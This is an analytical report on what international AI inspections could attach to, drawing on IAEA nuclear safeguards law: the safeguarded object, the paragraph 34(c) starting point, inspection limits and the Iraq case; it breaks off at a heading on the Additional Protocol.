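# What AI inspections should attach to: the safeguarded object and the starting point of nuclear safeguards

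## What do nuclear safeguards attach to, and what could take that place in AI?

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. Safeguards agreements define the safeguarded object, which inspectors must account for, as nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium in specified forms). An agreement on inspecting advanced AI would need a similar definition, but nobody has settled on one. Inspections could attach to specialised chips, the clusters built from them, the training runs that produce a model, or the finished model's weights. The choice would largely determine what inspectors could examine.

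No international AI inspection mandate exists as of December 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the declaration sets no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026), and its text gives nobody a right to inspect (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

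### How material became the object

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its Statute allows safeguards on a wide range of things, including equipment, facilities, services and information that the agency has supplied. Early agreements used this latitude. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls them item-specific agreements because each one lists the items it covers, such as a reactor or a stock of heavy water for use in reactors. The agreement does not cover the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

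A few such agreements lasted beyond the period when they were made, and they show how awkward the item-by-item approach can be. Shea, an IAEA safeguards official, described in 1999 how it worked at India's PREFRE plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant came under safeguards when it processed safeguarded fuel. The plutonium from that fuel remained under safeguards while another plant made it into new fuel, although the agreements let India substitute other plutonium during manufacture.

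The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, broadened safeguards. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards as a check on that promise. The treaty attaches these safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", wherever the state has jurisdiction or control. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) describes them more broadly, as covering all nuclear material and all nuclear facilities in a state.

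In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text, INFCIRC/153, for putting this into practice. An agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in its peaceful activities. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of it. Neither paragraph attaches safeguards to reactors, scientists or knowledge. Inspectors enter reactors because there is fuel inside. The IAEA's rules on technical assistance normally require no safeguards for fellowships and scientific visits, so knowledge can mostly be shared without them.

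The word "peaceful" also limits the definition. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept comprehensive safeguards, though each has volunteered some of its civilian facilities or material for inspection.

### What counts as nuclear material

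The Statute divides nuclear material into two legal classes. Source material, such as natural uranium, is the raw material of the fuel cycle. Special fissionable material, such as plutonium-239, comes from enrichment plants and reactors. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, above its natural level of about 0.7%.

Inspectors use another division alongside the legal one, according to how close a material is to a bomb. Direct-use material, such as high enriched uranium, can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment and without transmutation, the conversion of one element or isotope into another by nuclear reactions. Indirect-use material, such as low enriched uranium, needs one or the other. The two divisions do not line up, as the definitions that the IAEA gives make clear:

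| Material | Legal class | Closeness to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium | Source material | Indirect-use |
| Low enriched uranium (above the natural level, below 20% uranium-235) | Special fissionable material | Indirect-use |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more), uranium-233, plutonium* | Special fissionable material | Direct-use |

*Plutonium with 80% or more of the isotope plutonium-238 does not count as direct-use.

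Shea explains that safeguards cover thorium and natural uranium, which cannot explode as they are, because comprehensive safeguards are meant to raise the alarm before a state has its first weapon. Watching the ingredients as well as the finished explosive material gives inspectors more chances to notice a weapons effort. Ore falls outside the definition, and full procedures begin only when material reaches the purity described in paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, known as the starting point of safeguards.

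The Statute's definition also leaves out neptunium and americium, two fissionable metals that form in reactor fuel. The IAEA treats both as having possible uses in explosives, so it tracks separated stocks through a special monitoring scheme with the states concerned. The Board of Governors can add materials to the definition, but under INFCIRC/153 an addition binds a state with an agreement already in force only when that state accepts it. A material that might be used in a bomb can therefore stay outside the definition for decades.

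### Why material was a workable object

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives three reasons why nuclear safeguards focus on uranium and plutonium. Getting hold of weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, the materials are relatively rare, and they emit radiation, which makes them easier to track. In general terms, a good safeguarded object is necessary for a weapon, scarce and measurable. The accounting rules also rely on material being conserved and always having a location.

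Fissionable material is a suitable object for safeguards mainly because every known nuclear weapon design needs it, whatever missile or aircraft is to carry the weapon. According to Baker, designing and assembling the device is relatively simple compared with obtaining the material. A state that has a design but no material cannot build a bomb, so inspectors who can account for all the material do not need to examine every physicist's work.

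Direct-use material is much scarcer than other nuclear material. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and high enriched uranium doesn't occur at all, so a state has to produce plutonium in a reactor or high enriched uranium in an enrichment plant, or get the material from someone who has. Natural uranium is a bulk commodity by comparison. For planning, the IAEA uses 10 tonnes as the amount of natural uranium that could yield one weapon, compared with 8 kilograms of plutonium.

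Inspectors can measure nuclear material with fairly ordinary methods. They count fuel assemblies, tip cans to feel whether the weight is right, use scales and radiation detectors, and send samples to laboratories. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to measure than sealed fuel. Some material always lodges in pipes and filters. Operators estimate that amount from models of the equipment, with larger errors than in a normal measurement.

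Conservation is what turns these measurements into evidence. A kilogram of uranium that enters a plant has to leave it, stay in it or go missing. Reactors complicate this, since they turn some uranium into plutonium, but the physics is well understood and the accounts have entries for both production and loss. Inspectors can then work out a balance for any part of a plant over any period:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured*

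The answer is rarely exactly zero because of measurement error. A gap too large for measurement error to explain calls for an investigation. The calculation would be pointless if material could multiply or vanish without showing up in the books.

Finally, nuclear material always has a physical location. Declared material sits in a particular drum, tank or fuel assembly, in an area whose boundaries the state has declared, so inspectors can seal it or point a camera at it. But inspectors may not know where all of a state's material is. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons with the help of secret facilities while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Governments kept material as the safeguarded object and addressed the problem of finding it through the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that widens what states declare and where inspectors may go.

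### From chip to model

An AI model also has a production chain. It starts with the AI chip, a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train or run AI models. The familiar kinds are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, and the chips then go into servers, mostly in large data centres.

A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators connect many of them into a compute cluster, a set of chips located or networked together to work on one task. Each chip handles part of the calculation and constantly exchanges intermediate results with other chips. Baker deals with AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, because verification looks most tractable there.

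On the cluster, the developer carries out a training run, a computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights typically start out more or less random. The software feeds in a batch of data, compares the model's output with a target, nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps. Developers usually follow a large first run with further training runs that start from the existing weights and adjust them, for instance to make the model better at following instructions.

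Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file, suitable software and enough chips can use the model. The chips load the weights, apply them to a question or task and produce an output. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it from scratch.

The four candidate objects in this chain are AI chips, compute clusters, training runs and model weights. All four come before the AI is used, much as nuclear material comes before the bomb. But AI production resembles the nuclear fuel cycle less closely than the word "chain" suggests, because no single material passes through every stage. Nuclear inspectors can follow uranium from the mill through enrichment and fuel fabrication into a reactor, where some of it becomes plutonium. AI chips do not become part of the weights. After a training run, the chips can be used for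 other work, and the weights can be moved to chips that were not used in the training.

The AI candidates are different kinds of thing, whereas natural uranium and plutonium are the same kind of thing at different stages of production. A chip is a manufactured item and a cluster is an installation; both have a physical location, and inspectors could count them. A training run is an event, and once it has finished, inspectors can examine only its records and results. Weights are information, and copying them leaves the original in place, so the nuclear balance equation has no obvious counterpart for them. A drafter's choice among these determines what kind of evidence inspectors will work with, as well as how early in production they start.

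### Trigger, object and access

An inspection mandate has to settle three things separately, though discussions of AI treaties easily confuse them. The trigger is the fact that brings the mandate into force in a given case. The safeguarded object is what inspectors account for and verify. The scope of access is the places, records, equipment and information that they may legally examine.

Nuclear law distinguishes between the trigger for safeguards, the object they attach to, and the scope of inspectors' access. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, a supplier may not provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with equipment specially designed for producing or processing special fissionable material unless safeguards cover the material involved. If a company wants to export parts for an enrichment plant, the export is the trigger, and the uranium is the object. Inspectors account for the uranium, but their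 access is broader because they also need the plant's layout and operating records to know where uranium could go.

An example in Baker shows how the same separation could work for AI. In it, a few leading countries agree that any training run with certain high-risk features, such as computing power above some high threshold, needs advance approval from an independent auditor. The training run is the trigger, but Baker's verification would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that those mechanisms were present and intact. In practice they would be accounting for chips. They might not get access to the training data or the weights, because Baker expects chip users to resist anything that exposes sensitive data or software. People who call this "a treaty on training runs" could therefore have quite different inspections in mind.

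Another of Baker's example rules would make developers stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Checking compliance would require different access, because even a complete and accurate count of every chip in the country would not show whether a developer had obeyed. Someone would have to run the benchmark on the model or have a trustworthy way of confirming the result.

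## Where in the fuel cycle do safeguards begin, and why has that point moved?

Uranium passes through several plants between the mine and a reactor, and full safeguards begin partway through. Paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153 defines the starting point by the quality of the material, without naming a plant or a chemical. The wording has not changed since 1971, but the IAEA has twice moved the point where it applies full procedures, each time closer to the mine.

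### From ore to fuel

Mining companies dig uranium ore from open pits and underground mines, or dissolve the uranium in place and pump the solution to the surface. They extract the uranium and concentrate it into yellowcake, a coarse powder formally called uranium ore concentrate. Most producers make it as the oxide U3O8 and ship it in 205-litre drums (McGinnis 2013, *An Overview of Process Monitoring*). A drum holds roughly half a tonne. Yellowcake still contains too many impurities for most nuclear uses.

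A conversion plant purifies yellowcake and changes the uranium's chemical form. In the usual process, described in *Model of a Generic Natural Uranium Conversion Plant* (Raffo-Caiado, Begovich and colleagues, 2009), the plant dissolves the yellowcake in nitric acid. It then uses a solvent to separate the uranium from the impurities, which yields a solution of purified uranyl nitrate. Later steps turn the solution into a solid oxide, then uranium tetrafluoride, and finally uranium hexafluoride (UF6). Where the yellowcake is already fairly pure, some plants use a "dry" process that skips the acid and solvent and purifies the UF6 at the end.

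UF6 is a solid at room temperature and turns to vapour at about 57°C, which suits enrichment plants because they work with gas. It travels to them in 14-ton steel cylinders. After enrichment, a fuel fabrication plant converts the uranium to uranium dioxide and presses it into pellets. Pressurised heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so their fuel skips enrichment. Conversion plants can also turn uranium tetrafluoride into metal, and their products can support a weapons programme as well as a civilian one.

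### Where the law draws its lines

Paragraph 33 excludes material in mining or ore processing. The IAEA glossary classifies ore concentrate such as yellowcake as source material, so yellowcake is nuclear material and is part of the safeguarded object, but most of it has not reached the starting point of safeguards. Safeguards staff call uranium or thorium in this condition pre-34(c) material.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires only trade reports for pre-34(c) material. Under paragraph 34(a), a state that exports the material to a non-nuclear-weapon state, directly or through another country, must tell the IAEA its quantity, composition and destination. Under 34(b), a state that imports it must report the quantity and composition. Neither duty applies if the trade is specifically for non-nuclear purposes. In its guide to the information that states provide, the IAEA (2016) asks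 for at least an annual summary but prefers monthly or quarterly reports. Its staff compare exporters' and importers' reports to find shipments that only one side has recorded.

Paragraph 34(a) also does not cover exports to the five nuclear-weapon states. McGinnis gives the example of Brazil, which has sent ammonium diuranate, a form of yellowcake, to France. Brazil's safeguards agreement did not require it to report these exports to the IAEA, so any report was voluntary or made under a commercial contract.

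Full procedures start under paragraph 34(c) when material of a "composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically ..." leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or is imported into the state. From then on, the operator keeps a running account of the material, the state reports changes to the IAEA, and inspectors check both against their own measurements. Material from later stages in the fuel cycle, such as enriched uranium, comes under the same procedures on import.

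INFCIRC/153 also supports treating the early stages lightly, because it directs the IAEA to concentrate verification on material from which someone could readily make a nuclear weapon and to minimise it for other material. Yellowcake is several industrial steps from a weapon. It is also hard to account for at the source. McGinnis points out that the uranium content of ore varies, that equipment at a mine or mill is large and hard to reach, and that the extraction chemicals limit the accuracy of measurements. An inspector drawing up a material balance there would start with a poor estimate of how much uranium went in.

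Paragraph 34(c) gives no purity figure or list of suitable compounds, so someone has to decide which materials qualify. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* (2017), the agency determines the starting point of safeguards and discusses it with the national authority responsible for them. A state that is unsure about a material can invite IAEA staff to examine it.

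### From the end of the conversion plant to the middle

For about three decades the IAEA treated only the final products of a conversion plant, UF6 or oxide, as suitable for fuel or enrichment, so its full accounts excluded everything upstream of them. In 2003 the agency changed its reading in an internal document, Policy Paper 18, *Safeguards Measures Applicable in Conversion Plants Processing Natural Uranium*. It decided that purified uranyl nitrate was also suitable, which moved the starting point to the middle of the plant.

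Uranyl nitrate solution can be difficult to measure as it flows between tanks. Raffo-Caiado and colleagues explain that where a plant cannot account for it, the policy applies full procedures further upstream, if necessary as far as the yellowcake that enters the process. The policy also called for more information from states about plant design.

An operator could exploit a late starting point in two ways, both described in *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Natural Uranium Conversion Plants* (Loden and Begovich, 2012). The operator might divert pure material for use elsewhere, or feed undeclared yellowcake into the plant and make pure uranium that is missing from the accounts. Accounts that begin at the final output offer little protection against either, because uranium can leave halfway through the process, before anyone has recorded it. The plant that Raffo-Caiado and colleagues modelled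 takes in 500 tonnes of uranium a year, so diverting 2% would yield the 10 tonnes that the IAEA associates with one weapon.

The change brought Blind River, a Canadian refinery owned by the uranium company Cameco, under IAEA safeguards for the first time. Full procedures began when workers added drums of yellowcake to the production line. Vestergaard (2015) describes the case in *moving the starting point of nuclear safeguards*, an article republished by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

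The tens of thousands of drums in storage at Blind River stayed outside safeguards because the yellowcake in them was still pre-34(c) material. Twenty drums hold about 10 tonnes, enough for roughly one weapon after much further processing, so even 10,000 drums would correspond to some 500 weapons. Moving a drum from the storage yard to the production line changed its legal status, although its contents were the same.

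### From the conversion plant to the mill

Policy Paper 21 moved the starting point further upstream. It identified some ore concentrates and uranium-bearing solutions as suitable for fuel fabrication or enrichment, even though they come before the product stage of a conversion plant. Full accountancy for material that pure can begin when it leaves the mill.

Writers in 2015 disagreed about the status of Policy Paper 21. The Stimson Center article describes it as a proposal that the IAEA was still considering. *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry* (2015), by Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne of the US Department of Energy and its laboratories, says it was published in December 2013. Vestergaard herself, in a talk in June 2015, presented it as a clarification that the agency had developed ten years after Policy Paper 18, according to *Governing Uranium* (2015), a summary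 from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The December 2013 date is almost certainly right.

Later IAEA documents apply the substance of the policy without drawing attention to it. The 2016 guide says that ore concentrate from a concentration plant counts as 34(c) material, and is subject to full reporting, if it is pure enough. The 2017 guide on conversion plants adds that yellowcake is often outside the full procedures. The entry on the starting point in the 2022 IAEA glossary, which has no legal status, repeats the purity test but does not mention Policy Paper 21 or any particular compound. These documents suggest that the rule is in use but that most yellowcake remains pre-34(c) material. An outsider cannot tell from them exactly how pure material must be to qualify as 34(c) material.

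The starting point moved partly because some suppliers had begun to advertise ore concentrate as pure enough to go straight into fuel fabrication. If that was true, a state could buy or make material that met the test in paragraph 34(c) without using the conversion plant where inspectors expected to find it. Researchers at the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory had already asked in *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate* (2013) whether purer concentrate meant that some safeguards should move back to mines and mills.

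The Stimson Center article gives a second reason. Several states seeking nuclear weapons had obtained uranium as ore or yellowcake, the stages at which international controls were weakest. Mining was also spreading to countries with little or no nuclear regulation. McGinnis was more worried about insiders. In his scenario, a group of managers or process engineers produces more yellowcake than the company declares, stores it, and sells it on the black market to a state with a secret weapons programme. Trade reports would not reveal this, because neither the seller nor the buyer would file one.

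### Interpretation or expansion?

Brazil held that Policy Paper 18 went beyond the framework of its safeguards agreement, which it and Argentina share with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian–Argentine inspectorate. It still worked with the United States on ways to carry out the policy, and that project produced the 2009 study of conversion plants. Uranium suppliers had reservations about Policy Paper 21, and Vestergaard expected a number of member states to contest it.

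Some of the objections concerned cost and capacity. Mei and colleagues warned that countries whose mills produce sufficiently pure concentrate would need laws and procedures for reporting it. Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan were among the suppliers likely to face new requirements. Mills had not had to meet this standard before. In the United States, McGinnis found that the nuclear regulator did not make producers report the yellowcake they kept on site, and that the national accounting system normally recorded it only when it left for a conversion plant. The IAEA would also have to decide how many inspectors it could spare for mills.

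Industry may have been better prepared than these rules suggest. Six of the seven largest uranium producers told a conference in Windhoek that they could already detect the loss of a single drum. How quickly they would notice and whom they would tell varied by company and country. Their controls were also designed to catch theft from the company, so a company or government could still hide production by leaving drums out of its records.

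Another complaint was that both policy papers were internal, so regulators and plant operators had to comply with a threshold whose precise definition was not public. Vestergaard called on the IAEA to publish the papers.

According to the Stimson Center article, the IAEA told its critics that it has the legal power to introduce and apply internal policy papers. It could issue a new interpretation of paragraph 34(c) without any government's signature, but to change the paragraph itself it would have had to persuade governments one at a time, because INFCIRC/153 requires both the state and the agency to agree to any amendment.

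The agency has a good textual argument for starting safeguards at purified uranyl nitrate. Paragraph 34(c) applies when suitable material leaves "the plant or the process stage" that produced it, so its drafters evidently allowed for a starting point inside a plant. The text also supports starting at very pure yellowcake. Material inside the mill falls under the exclusion for ore processing, but concentrate that leaves the mill and is suitable for fuel meets the test, whatever the industry calls it.

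The fallback in Policy Paper 18 is harder to defend from the text alone. It allows full procedures to begin at the plant's entrance with ordinary yellowcake, which does not pass the purity test. The justification is that inspectors need a place where they can measure what goes in. That is a sensible practical reason for choosing a measurement point, but a state could reasonably object that it had agreed to a threshold based on purity.

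### Reports from before the starting point

The Additional Protocol addresses the same gap without moving the starting point. It requires states that accept the protocol to declare more about what lies upstream.

Under Article 2.a(v), a state declares the location, operational status and annual production of its uranium mines, and gives similar information about the plants that concentrate uranium and thorium. The IAEA can ask for the production of an individual mine. Under Article 2.a(vi), the state declares pre-34(c) source material on its territory, whether it is in nuclear or non-nuclear use, along with imports and exports for specifically non-nuclear purposes. Paragraphs 34(a) and (b) leave out those shipments, so under the older rules a state could keep a cargo out of the reports by describing its purpose as non-nuclear, and the IAEA would have had no declaration to question.

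These declarations are much less detailed than full accounts. Under the British version of the protocol, which the UK Government (2024) published with its current safeguards agreement, information on mines "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy". As a nuclear-weapon state, the UK declares only those mines and plants that produce for non-nuclear-weapon states.

Inspectors have some ways to check the information they receive, including satellite images, samples and the visits that the protocol calls complementary access. But in 2013 McGinnis judged that the IAEA lacked the staff and technology to independently verify all of a state's uranium that had not reached the starting point. Inspectors can use annual production figures to tell that a mine's declared output is implausible for its size, but not that a particular drum is missing.

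Governments can agree to closer monitoring in a special case. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was the first nonproliferation agreement to provide for detailed monitoring of a state's uranium production and stocks, according to Trust & Verify's *Safeguarding the Front-end of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2015). The deal added obligations for Iran alone and did not change paragraph 34.

### How material leaves the accounts

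Without rules for ending safeguards, the accounts would accumulate material that nobody could use again. Paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153 ends safeguards when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed (as uranium is by fission in a reactor), has become too dilute for any relevant nuclear activity, or is "practicably irrecoverable". Safeguards under a state's agreement also end when the state exports material and the recipient state takes over responsibility for it.

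Paragraph 13 covers non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, for which the state and the IAEA agree on the circumstances in which safeguards can end. Paragraph 35 also requires both to consider the material practicably irrecoverable.

If nuclear material in waste could in principle be recovered but the state considers recovery impracticable or undesirable for now, paragraph 35 requires the state and the IAEA to consult on appropriate measures. The material can then be classed as retained waste, which stays under safeguards with less reporting. Under the 2016 IAEA guide, safeguards on waste can end only after treatment that fixes it in a material such as glass, concrete or bitumen. Even then, a state with an Additional Protocol must report where it keeps or further processes intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233.

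An exemption is more easily reversible than termination. Paragraph 36 allows a state to request one because of how it uses the material, for instance gram quantities in the sensing component of an instrument, or recoverable material in a non-nuclear product. Plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238 also qualifies. Paragraph 37 allows exemptions by quantity, up to these totals for the whole state:

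- 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, counted by a formula that depends on enrichment
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and depleted uranium with more than 0.5% uranium-235
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5%
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The IAEA's Board can raise the limits. For special fissionable material, plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium at 20% enrichment or above counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, which is simply the weight of the uranium-235 in it. Uranium below 20%, but above the natural level, gets a discount:

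*counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²*

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 10% counts as 0.5 kilograms (10 × 5 × 0.1²), or half of the 1-kilogram allowance, even though it contains a full kilogram of uranium-235. Because the formula squares the enrichment level, the amount of uranium the allowance covers shrinks quickly as the material gets closer to weapon-usable, from 80 kilograms at 5% to 5 kilograms at 20%. At exactly 20% the two formulas give the same answer, so there is no jump at the line between low and high enrichment.

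The limit for natural uranium is more generous, since it equals the IAEA's one-weapon figure for that material, whereas the limit for plutonium is an eighth of the plutonium figure. The national authority must still keep track of exempt material, and the Additional Protocol requires the state to declare the quantities, uses and locations of material exempt under paragraph 37. A typical example of exempt material is depleted uranium used as shielding in shipping containers for radioactive sources. If the state wants to process exempt material or store it with safeguarded material, full procedures apply again.

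Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol, the obligations therefore increase and then fall away:

| Condition of the material | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Ore in mining or processing | Declare mines and concentration plants |
| Pre-34(c) material, including most yellowcake | Declare holdings and report trade |
| Material that meets 34(c), and everything made from it | Keep full accounts and admit inspectors to check them |
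| Exempt material | Keep track of it, with reduced reporting to the IAEA |
| Material on which safeguards have ended | Nothing further, except for declarations about certain wastes |

Full accountancy starts when uranium is suitable for making fuel or for enrichment, and it stops when nobody can practicably use the material for a relevant nuclear purpose. Both points depend on how useful the material is. An AI mandate with the same structure would need comparable tests for when full accountancy starts and stops.

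## How does the defined object limit what inspectors may examine?

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), nearly all of inspectors' rights are rights to learn about nuclear material, such as how much there is or how it moves through a plant. Inspectors have no general right to look around a country's nuclear industry. The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), applies this restriction to the information a state hands over, the places inspectors enter and the number of days they can spend there.

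### Information about the material

Paragraph 8 entitles the IAEA to information about safeguarded material and the facility features relevant to safeguarding it, but the agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. At a fuel plant, this covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location, and a layout showing where material is held and which equipment processes it. The agency normally couldn't ask about the plant's finances, because they don't help it account for uranium.

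Under paragraph 46, the IAEA may use these plans to divide the plant into material balance areas, each with its own accounts, and to decide where to measure flows, when to take inventory and where to put seals and cameras. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches its plans.

Operators must also keep two kinds of records for at least five years. Accounting records show the stock in each area and every change to it. Operating records contain the data behind those figures, such as tank calibrations and estimates of measurement error.

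Some of this information is commercially valuable. Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect industrial secrets and sharply limits whom it may share them with. A state can keep especially sensitive plans on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. Under paragraph 46(b)(iv), it can also ask for a special material balance area around a secret process step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area and do not need to see the process. This method would not work for something an operator could copy inside the area.

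### Where inspectors may go

INFCIRC/153 provides for three types of inspection, with different purposes and limits:

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the state's initial report and later changes, or material entering or leaving the country | Places where the report or related inspections indicate material, and notified shipping or unpacking locations | One week, or 24 hours for international transfers |
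| Routine | Check reports against records and verify the material | Agreed strategic points, and the required records | 24 hours for sealed stores and processing plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, otherwise one week |
| Special | Check a report of a possible loss, or resolve a matter on which the state's information is inadequate | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

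In a routine inspection under paragraph 72, inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records and verify the "location, identity, quantity and composition" of the material. They may also investigate the possible causes of a discrepancy. Paragraph 74 lets them take their own measurements, test the operator's instruments and use surveillance equipment.

Paragraph 76(c) confines these visits to strategic points, locations chosen so that measurements and surveillance there are together enough to follow the material. The IAEA and the state list these points in a more detailed document called the subsidiary arrangements. At a fuel plant, they might include the store and the weighing station, but not a neighbouring workshop that has no uranium. Inspectors can make some routine visits unannounced, but still only to the agreed points. They may not operate equipment or order the staff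 to do so.

A special inspection can cover places beyond those open to routine inspections, but only if the state agrees. Under paragraph 73(b), the IAEA may seek one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities. Paragraph 77 requires the two sides to consult first.

If the state refuses access, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors or an arbitral tribunal. The Board can also decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without waiting for the dispute to end. A state that still refuses risks a report to the UN Security Council.

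The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) cites a 1991 IAEA document on what could justify a special inspection. The IAEA would need plausible information, not adequately explained, that the state had nuclear material outside safeguards or a facility it should have reported. Even special inspections, which allow wider access, therefore normally depend on a suspicion about nuclear material or the plants that handle it.

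### What a material balance can show

Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's checks should be the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area over a set period, with limits of accuracy. For example, an imaginary plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 140 kilograms, ships 140 kilograms and ends the year with a measured stock of 398.5 kilograms.

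*400 + 140 − 140 − 398.5 = 1.5 kilograms unaccounted for*

Suppose the measurements together could be wrong by 3 kilograms in either direction. The result is then consistent with no loss, but also with a real loss of up to 4.5 kilograms, which is less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA associates with one weapon.

At a plant ten times as large with the same percentage error, the gap would be 15 kilograms, and as much as 45 kilograms could be missing. An operator could steal an amount small enough to pass for measurement error. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson list this method, called "diversion into material unaccounted for", among the concealment methods that inspectors plan for.

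Smaller balance areas help, and paragraph 46 says their size should be related to the accuracy of the balance. Seals and cameras provide evidence that does not depend on weighing. If a sealed container is intact, inspectors have good reason to think its contents are still there, even if the plant's overall balance is imprecise.

### How quantity limits inspection time

Paragraphs 79 and 80 cap routine inspections according to the type of facility and, in most cases, the amount of material it holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. The unit is the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material closer to weapon use:

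- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment.
- Natural uranium counts as one ten-thousandth of its weight.

A facility with no more than five effective kilograms can receive at most one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, the agreement sets a maximum number of inspector-days, each allowing one inspector up to eight hours at the facility.

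For a plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is 30 times the square root of the number of effective kilograms, and the ceiling is never below 450 days. The imaginary plutonium plant has 400 effective kilograms:

*30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year*

A conversion plant that handles 500 tonnes of natural uranium a year has only 50 effective kilograms. The formula for less sensitive plants starts at 100 days and adds 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

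*100 + (0.4 × 50) = 120 inspector-days a year*

Each plant handles enough material for about 50 weapons, by the IAEA's planning figures. The plutonium plant can receive five times as much inspection because its material needs far less work before someone could use it in a bomb. The inspection ceiling rises with the square root of the stock, so four times as much plutonium only doubles the ceiling. A reactor above the five-kilogram threshold has a ceiling of 50 days, whatever its size.

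These figures are ceilings, and paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. The actual effort also depends on factors such as the quality of the state's own accounting and whether the material is loose powder or separate items. Inspectors have no reason to make a routine visit to a laboratory that has never held nuclear material, even if its staff are designing a bomb.

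### Iraq's undeclared programme

In Iraq, this system missed a large secret weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly verified the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found no diversion. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered the programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where IAEA inspectors had been checking declared reactor fuel.

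Bytchkov and Carlson explain that inspectors in that period expected a violation to produce an anomaly they could detect, and concentrated on ways an operator might remove a weapon's worth of material from a declared location. But secret plants using undeclared material could operate without affecting the declared accounts. Inspectors were checking whether the state's reports were correct, but had little means of establishing whether they were complete.

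Two decades later, lawyers and diplomats still disagreed about whether the IAEA had been entitled to check that states' declarations were complete. Ford (2012), in *IAEA Legal Standards*, republished an exchange between himself, the law professor Daniel Joyner and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo. Joyner argued that a comprehensive safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to verify only declared material. He argued, in effect, that no one would have needed the Additional Protocol if the IAEA already had authority to look for undeclared material.

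Ford replied that paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 requires safeguards on "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. He argued that, on Joyner's reading, a state could escape its obligations by leaving material out of its declaration. Persbo added that IAEA member states had endorsed checking that declarations are both correct and complete, and quoted an IAEA director general who attributed the earlier weakness to practical rather than legal considerations.

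There is also a dispute about who can settle the question. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) objected that the agency cited its own Board's decisions as authority for its reading of the law. That is a fair objection to relying on the Board alone, but Ford's argument from the text does not depend on the Board's decisions. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* also defends the broader reading, which is the more convincing one. A reasonable answer to Joyner's question is that an agency can have a duty to look for undeclared material without having good tools for finding it. The Congressional Research Service quotes the IAEA as calling its tools under a comprehensive agreement alone "limited".

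### What the Additional Protocol added

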